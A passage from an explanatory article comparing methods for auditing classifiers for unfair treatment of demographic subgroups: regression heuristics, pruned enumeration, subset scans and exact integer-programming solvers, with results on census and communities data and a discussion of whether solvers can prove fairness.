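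3. Put everyone with a predicted score above zero into a group. These people have attributes that tend to go with rejection.
4. Compute the group's γ-unfairness from the actual decisions.

People outside the group have the same γ-unfairness in the opposite direction, so one regression covers both favourable and unfavourable treatment. For false positive rates, the auditor scores only people whose true label is negative in this way and gives everyone else a score of zero.

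The method works well when disadvantages add up. In the example below, the four groups are equally large.

| Acceptance rate | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 60% | 90% |
| Women | 30% | 60% |

The regression predicts a score of +0.3 for Black women, −0.3 for white men and zero for everyone else. The auditor therefore selects Black women, whose γ-unfairness is 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075, and no other group has a higher value.

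The same method fails on the toy example from the first section, in which the classifier accepts only Black men and white women. Acceptance rates don't differ by race alone or by sex alone, so the regression predicts zero for everyone and the auditor finds nothing. Yet Black women are a linear subgroup, the kind this auditor is meant to find, and have a γ-unfairness of 0.125. In real data, small chance differences would decide which group the regression picked out. Adding a column for each pair of attributes would fix the problem in this example, and 18 attributes would need only 153 extra columns. But the regression would still miss patterns that involve three attributes.

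The method is attractive because it is fast. Fitting a regression on 18 attributes to 1,994 communities takes roughly 650,000 multiplications, which a computer can do in milliseconds. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that the unfairness it detects is only a lower bound. If the method finds a group with a score of 0.03, the worst score is at least 0.03, but if it finds no group, the worst score remains unknown.

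### The training game

Kearns and colleagues use this auditor mainly to train fairer classifiers. Their algorithm is a game between two programs, a Learner and an Auditor. In each round, the Learner chooses the classifier with the lowest sum of errors and penalties for unfairness to the groups found so far. The Auditor then looks for the group that the average of all the Learner's classifiers treats worst. If the unfairness to that group exceeds the limit, the Learner is penalized for it in later rounds. The final model makes each decision with a classifier drawn at random from one of the rounds.

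If both programs always found the best move, the mixture would eventually approach the most accurate one that meets the limit. The theory doesn't guarantee this when both programs use regression.

On the communities data, runs of the game with all 18 protected attributes produced trade-offs ranging from about 12% error with an unfairness of 0.025 to about 21% error with no unfairness. Most runs had settled after 8,000 rounds.

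The figure of zero means only that the regression found no unfairly treated group. If the Auditor misses a group, the Learner incurs no penalty for it, so training can leave that group as badly off as before. Training could also move unfairness into patterns that the regression cannot detect, much as single-attribute training can move it into combinations of attributes. The brute-force check on two attributes found no sign of this, but it is weak evidence about the other 16.

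### Skipping groups that are too small

Pruned enumeration starts with broad groups and adds conditions one at a time, stopping wherever further conditions cannot produce a group worth reporting. It works because adding a condition never makes a group larger. If only 300 applicants are Black women, a program that reports only groups of at least 400 can skip every group that adds a condition to "Black and female", such as Black women over 60. Retail analysts have used the same rule since the 1990s to find products that customers often buy together.

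With γ-unfairness, the auditor doesn't have to choose the minimum arbitrarily. If a lender accepts half of all applicants, no group's rate can be more than 50 points from the overall rate, so only a group with more than 4% of the population can exceed a limit of 0.02. In general, the smallest share that matters is

γ ÷ (the overall acceptance rate or the overall rejection rate, whichever is larger)

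and skipping anything smaller loses nothing.

A program can often stop even earlier if it counts decisions as well as people. The most extreme group that could exist inside a wider one contains only its rejected members or only its accepted members. No narrower group can therefore score more than the larger of these two products:

- share of the population that is in the group and rejected × overall acceptance rate
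- share of the population that is in the group and accepted × overall rejection rate

Suppose a lender accepts half of its 10,000 applicants, including 350 of the 700 Black women. Black women make up 7% of applicants, which is above the minimum size. But any narrower group of Black women can score at most 0.035 × 0.50 = 0.0175, so the program can skip all these narrower groups.

These rules can greatly shorten the search. If 18 yes/no attributes each split the population evenly and independently, every group defined by five attributes falls below the 4% minimum. The program then only has to count groups defined by five or fewer attributes, which takes at most 5.5 minutes at a thousand groups a second. If the lender also treats all these groups about equally, the bound based on decisions stops the search after four attributes, which takes under a minute.

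Pruning works less well when most people share the same values. If each of the 18 attributes has one value that covers 90% of people, about 1.4 million conjunctions exceed the 4% minimum. With 40 attributes whose common values each cover 98% of people, even the group with all 40 common values contains 45% of the population, so more than a trillion conjunctions pass the size test. Most of them contain nearly the same people.

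Several tools use this approach. DivExplorer, published by Eliana Pastor and two co-authors in 2021, lists every conjunction above a minimum size, along with the gap between its rate and the overall rate. SliceLine, from the same year, looks for the groups in which a model makes the most serious errors. It also calculates how high a narrower group could score, so it can skip large groups that cannot rank near the top.

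When such a program finishes without finding a violation, it has proved that every conjunction above the minimum size is within the limit on that dataset. If the auditor derived the minimum from the γ limit, the proof also covers every smaller conjunction. The program only needs to count people and compare whole numbers, so rounding errors cannot affect the conclusion.

### Scanning one attribute at a time

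Subset scans are related to pruned enumeration, but they give up its guarantee so that they can search more kinds of group. Bias Scan, which Zhe Zhang and Daniel Neill introduced in 2016, searches for groups whose actual outcomes differ from a model's predictions. A group can include people with different values of an attribute, such as everyone in their twenties or seventies.

The scan starts from a randomly chosen group and improves it one attribute at a time, holding the others fixed. Ten age bands can be combined in 1,023 ways, but the scan avoids checking them all by ranking the bands by how far outcomes differ from predictions. The best combination is always either the top band, the top two, the top three, or so on up to all ten, so the scan checks only ten combinations. It then moves to the next attribute and continues until no change helps.

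This process can stop at a group that no single change would improve, even though a much worse-treated group exists elsewhere. Programs therefore repeat the scan from many random starting points. In the toy example, a scan that starts with everyone detects no difference by race or sex, but one that starts with women immediately detects a difference by race. More starting points make it more likely that the scan will find the worse-treated group, but a clean result still doesn't prove that no such group exists.

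### Turning the audit into an integer program

An exact solver is general-purpose software for finding the best solution to a problem under a set of rules. In 2025, Němeček and colleagues used one to calculate Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy (MSD), the largest difference between two populations in any conjunction subgroup's share. They wrote the search as a mixed-integer program, a problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers and every rule is a linear equation or inequality.

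The program has two sets of unknowns. For each condition j, such as "female" or "aged 20 to 29", uⱼ is 1 if the group's definition includes the condition and 0 if it doesn't. For each person i, yᵢ is 1 if the person belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. Two rules connect them:

- yᵢ ≤ 1 − uⱼ for every condition j that person i fails. One failed condition is enough to exclude the person.
- yᵢ ≥ 1 − (number of conditions in the definition that person i fails). Someone who fails none of them must be in the group.

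The solver then maximises the difference between the average of yᵢ in one population and its average in the other. One more yes/no unknown allows either population to have the higher average. The auditor can also set a minimum group size, which was ten records in the 2025 experiments.

Once the solver has chosen the conditions, the two rules force each yᵢ to be 0 or 1. The number of yes/no choices therefore depends on the number of categories, not the number of people. The largest set in the experiments had 14 attributes with 65 categories in total. The program can also merge people with identical protected attributes, which shrinks the problem further.

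The solver finds the best group by a process called branch and bound:

1. It first solves an easier version in which a condition can be partly included, for example with uⱼ = 0.5. The best score in this version is an upper limit on the true one.
2. It picks a condition, such as "female", and splits the problem into definitions that include it and definitions that don't.
3. It calculates an upper limit for each branch. If the solver has already found a group with a score of 0.05 and no definition with "female" can score above 0.04, it discards that whole branch.
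4. It keeps splitting until no remaining branch could beat the best group found.

A solver that runs out of time still reports the most unfair group it has found and an upper bound on how unfair any group could be. If that bound is below the auditor's threshold, the classifier passes even though the solver hasn't identified the worst group.

### Results on census data

Němeček and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets from the 2018 US census survey. In five, they compared Californians with different outcomes, such as people who earned more than $50,000 and people who didn't. In the other five, they compared the populations of two states, such as Hawaii and Maine. The smallest search covered four protected attributes and 1,229 subgroups, and the largest covered 14 attributes and about 5.8 billion subgroups. As in the smaller dataset, that count leaves out the cells. Including them would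 bring it to 5.9 billion.

The solver ran on five sample sizes per dataset and five random seeds per size, for a total of 250 runs. It proved its answer within ten minutes in all but 13 of them. Those 13 runs came from three datasets with many attributes and many records.

This saving is large but not enormous. At a million groups a second, a brute-force program would check 5.9 billion conjunctions in about 100 minutes. It would also need about 47 gigabytes of memory to store two counts per group, more than the 32 gigabytes on each machine in the experiments. The solver's advantage should grow as auditors add attributes, because brute force always has to check every conjunction.

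The solver also found a higher discrepancy than Ripper and BRCG-light, two programs that learn simple rules from data. Those programs gave inconsistent answers, sometimes even across repeated runs on the same records.

Measures that don't identify a specific group can hide large differences. Two standard measures of the distance between populations gave similar values, between 0.15 and 0.2, for Hawaii versus Maine and for Mississippi versus New Hampshire, but the MSD was about 0.7 for one pair and 0.3 for the other.

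### The same worst group under both measures

MSD and γ-unfairness look like different quantities, but in 2026 Němeček and colleagues proved that they always pick out the same worst group. The proof is short. Let p be the overall acceptance rate, s the group's share of the population, and a the share of the population that is both in the group and accepted. The group makes up a/p of accepted people and (s − a)/(1 − p) of rejected people. The difference between these two shares is

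a/p − (s − a)/(1 − p) = (a − sp) / (p(1 − p))

The absolute value of a − sp is the group's γ-unfairness. The divisor p(1 − p) depends only on the overall acceptance rate, so it is the same for every group and doesn't affect their ranking.

In the toy example, Black women are half of the rejected people and none of the accepted ones, a difference of 0.5. Dividing their γ-unfairness of 0.125 by the acceptance rate times the rejection rate (0.5 × 0.5) also gives 0.5. An auditor can convert a limit the same way. A γ limit of 0.02 corresponds to an MSD of 0.08 if the classifier accepts half of applicants, and 0.22 if it accepts 90%.

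### Comparing the solver with the heuristic auditor

In their 2026 experiments, Němeček and colleagues also compared the solver with GerryFair, the published code for the heuristic auditor. They drew random samples of 50,000 people from the five Californian datasets and treated the true outcomes as a classifier's decisions. For conjunctions, the solver proved which group was worst, and it was the same group under both measures, as the theorem requires. Finding these groups sometimes took more than five minutes, but never more than ten.

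For linear subgroups, the solver consistently found groups with notably higher unfairness than GerryFair did, on some datasets within five minutes. The solver had an advantage because it started from the answer given by GerryFair or a similar fast method. But it still had to improve on that answer, so the comparison shows that GerryFair missed worse-treated groups. GerryFair could therefore report that a classifier is fair when a certificate proves it is not.

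The solver reached its limit of 10,000 seconds, nearly three hours, without proving that the linear subgroups it found were the worst, and its answers differed depending on which of the two equivalent measures it maximised. Linear subgroups are harder for it because each distinct record needs its own yes/no variable. With up to 378,817 records and a limit of 24 hours, the solver typically came within 2% of its final score after a few minutes. On the largest dataset, it took about 1.3 hours to beat GerryFair's score.

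Conjunctions are also easier to interpret than linear subgroups. In data on Californians' travel times to work, for example, the worst conjunction was "female and white", whereas the linear subgroup had 18 weights, from −1.00 to 0.49, and a threshold of −1.12.

The solver can also replace the heuristic auditor during training. Each time training produces a candidate classifier, the solver searches for a group that exceeds the limit and adds a rule to protect it. This method needed rules for at most 47 groups, although the largest dataset had 56 million conjunctions. The exact guarantee covers only the training data. For other people, unfairness was often slightly over the limit, but mostly less than 1.5 times the limit.

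### A toolkit for auditors

*humancompatible.detect* (Matilla, Němeček and colleagues, 2025) describes a free Python toolkit that runs the MSD search in a few lines of code. The user supplies a table of records and names the protected attributes and the outcome, and the toolkit returns the worst group as a plain rule. In its included example, acceptance rates are equal for every race and every age band, but the toolkit finds that "Blue" people aged 0 to 18 fare worst, with an MSD of 0.111. If half of all applicants were accepted, that would be a γ-unfairness of 0.028.

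According to the developers' own comparison, none of five other Python toolkits guarantees finding the worst group. Two, Fairlearn and Themis-ml, measure unfairness only for groups that the user specifies. AIF360 includes a subset scan. FairTest repeatedly splits people into smaller groups, choosing the split that looks best at each step. This can miss the unfairness in the toy example, where a first split by either race or sex shows no difference.

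The new toolkit removes incomplete records before the search, so the audit leaves out applicants whose race or sex is unknown. In New York's hiring audits, these applicants sometimes outnumbered applicants whose race and sex were known. An auditor should report the number of removed records with the result.

### Finding every unfair combination

Davidson and Ravi used a solver to find all the unfairly treated groups instead of just the worst one. Their program looks for the group with the fewest attributes that is too rare in one category of decision and common enough in the others. For example, the group might make up at most 10% of one category but at least 20% of every other. After finding a group, the program adds a rule that excludes it and searches again.

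Their main test was the audit, described earlier, of a program that picks out unusual celebrity photographs. They used 50,000 photos with 40 labels. Some labels had several values, so the audit treated the 40 labels as 68 yes/no groups. The table compares the standard program with a version modified to treat each group fairly. A group counted as unfairly treated if its balance in either category was more than 20% away from the ideal.

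| Share of combinations treated unfairly | Standard version | "Fair" version |
|---|---|---|
| Two labels | 39% | 48% |
| Three labels | 49% | 64% |
| Two labels, weighted by scrutiny | 37% | 59% |
| Three labels, weighted by scrutiny | 53% | 78% |

The weighted rows account for how closely someone would examine each photo. The most unusual tenth of the selected photos counted for ten units of scrutiny and the least unusual tenth for one, so two groups with the same number of selected photos could receive very different amounts of scrutiny. Unfairness increased more on this measure.

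The test doesn't account for chance, and some combinations of three labels probably contain few selected photos. Part of the 64% may therefore be noise. But noise affects the standard version too, so it doesn't easily explain the increase.

The solver took sixteen hours to search for unfair combinations of three labels, which suggests that solvers are poorly suited to this kind of task. The 68 groups form only 50,116 sets of three, so a program that checks a thousand a second would finish in under a minute. The solver is slow here because it has to start a new search after every finding, and thousands of combinations are unfair. It is better suited to finding a single unfair group when there is no cap on the number of attributes.

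Davidson and Ravi audited an algorithm that sorts people into clusters while balancing one attribute, such as gender or education. Whichever attribute it balanced, at least two combinations of the others were unfairly distributed. They also audited California's 53 congressional districts, using each district's property tax base as a measure of living standards. The simplest unfair groups were concentrated in six districts and mostly involved race.

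### Whether a solver can prove fairness

Davidson and Ravi conclude that if their solver finds no group, no such unfairness exists. Hsu and colleagues object to this kind of reasoning, arguing that solvers are fast partly because they are not fully reliable when they report that no solution exists. Solvers round numbers and use complicated shortcuts to decide which branches to discard. An error in either could remove the branch that contains the unfairly treated group. In 2024, Hsu and colleagues described building solvers that are both fast and reliable when they report no solution as an open research problem.

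Němeček and colleagues don't directly answer the objection that solvers may be wrong. Their closest argument, in the 2026 paper, is that auditing is hard enough in theory to justify a method that can take exponential time. That argument only addresses the complaint that solvers are slow.

The objection doesn't apply when an audit finds an unfair group, since anyone can recompute the group's score from the data. When an audit finds none, the objection seems more serious for linear subgroups than for conjunctions. Membership in a linear subgroup depends on whether a weighted sum falls just above or just below a threshold, and the 2026 experiments could use GerryFair's answer as a starting point only when it was numerically stable. Conjunctions involve only zeros and ones, so rounding is less likely to make the audit miss a group that is far over the limit, although a mistake in the shortcuts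 still could.

An auditor can reduce the risk by running the same problem on a second solver. This is easy because the toolkit uses a free solver, HiGHS, while the published experiments used a commercial one, Gurobi. The auditor can also change some decisions to create an unfairly treated group and check that the solver finds it, or use a brute-force program to check every conjunction of up to three or four attributes by counting. These checks make an error less likely but don't prove the solver's answer correct. Pruned enumeration gives a more reliable answer when it can finish.

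| Method | Attributes handled | What a clean result proves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression heuristic, linear subgroups | 18 in the communities data | Nothing about the worst group | Milliseconds per audit |
| Subset scan | Many, if divided into categories | Nothing about the worst group | Grows with the number of random starts |
| Pruned enumeration, conjunctions | 18 if evenly split; possibly far fewer if most people share the same values | Every conjunction above the minimum size is within the limit | 5.5 minutes for 18 evenly split attributes on a slow program |
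| Exact solver, conjunctions | 14, with 5.9 billion conjunctions | Every conjunction is within the limit, if the solver made no error | Under 10 minutes in 237 of 250 runs |
| Exact solver, linear subgroups | 4 to 12 | Only that no group exceeds the solver's upper limit, if the solver made no error | No proven worst group after nearly 3 hours |
| Repeated solver search for all unfair groups | 40 labels, up to three at a time | No combination fails the test, if the solver made no error | 16 hours for sets of three |
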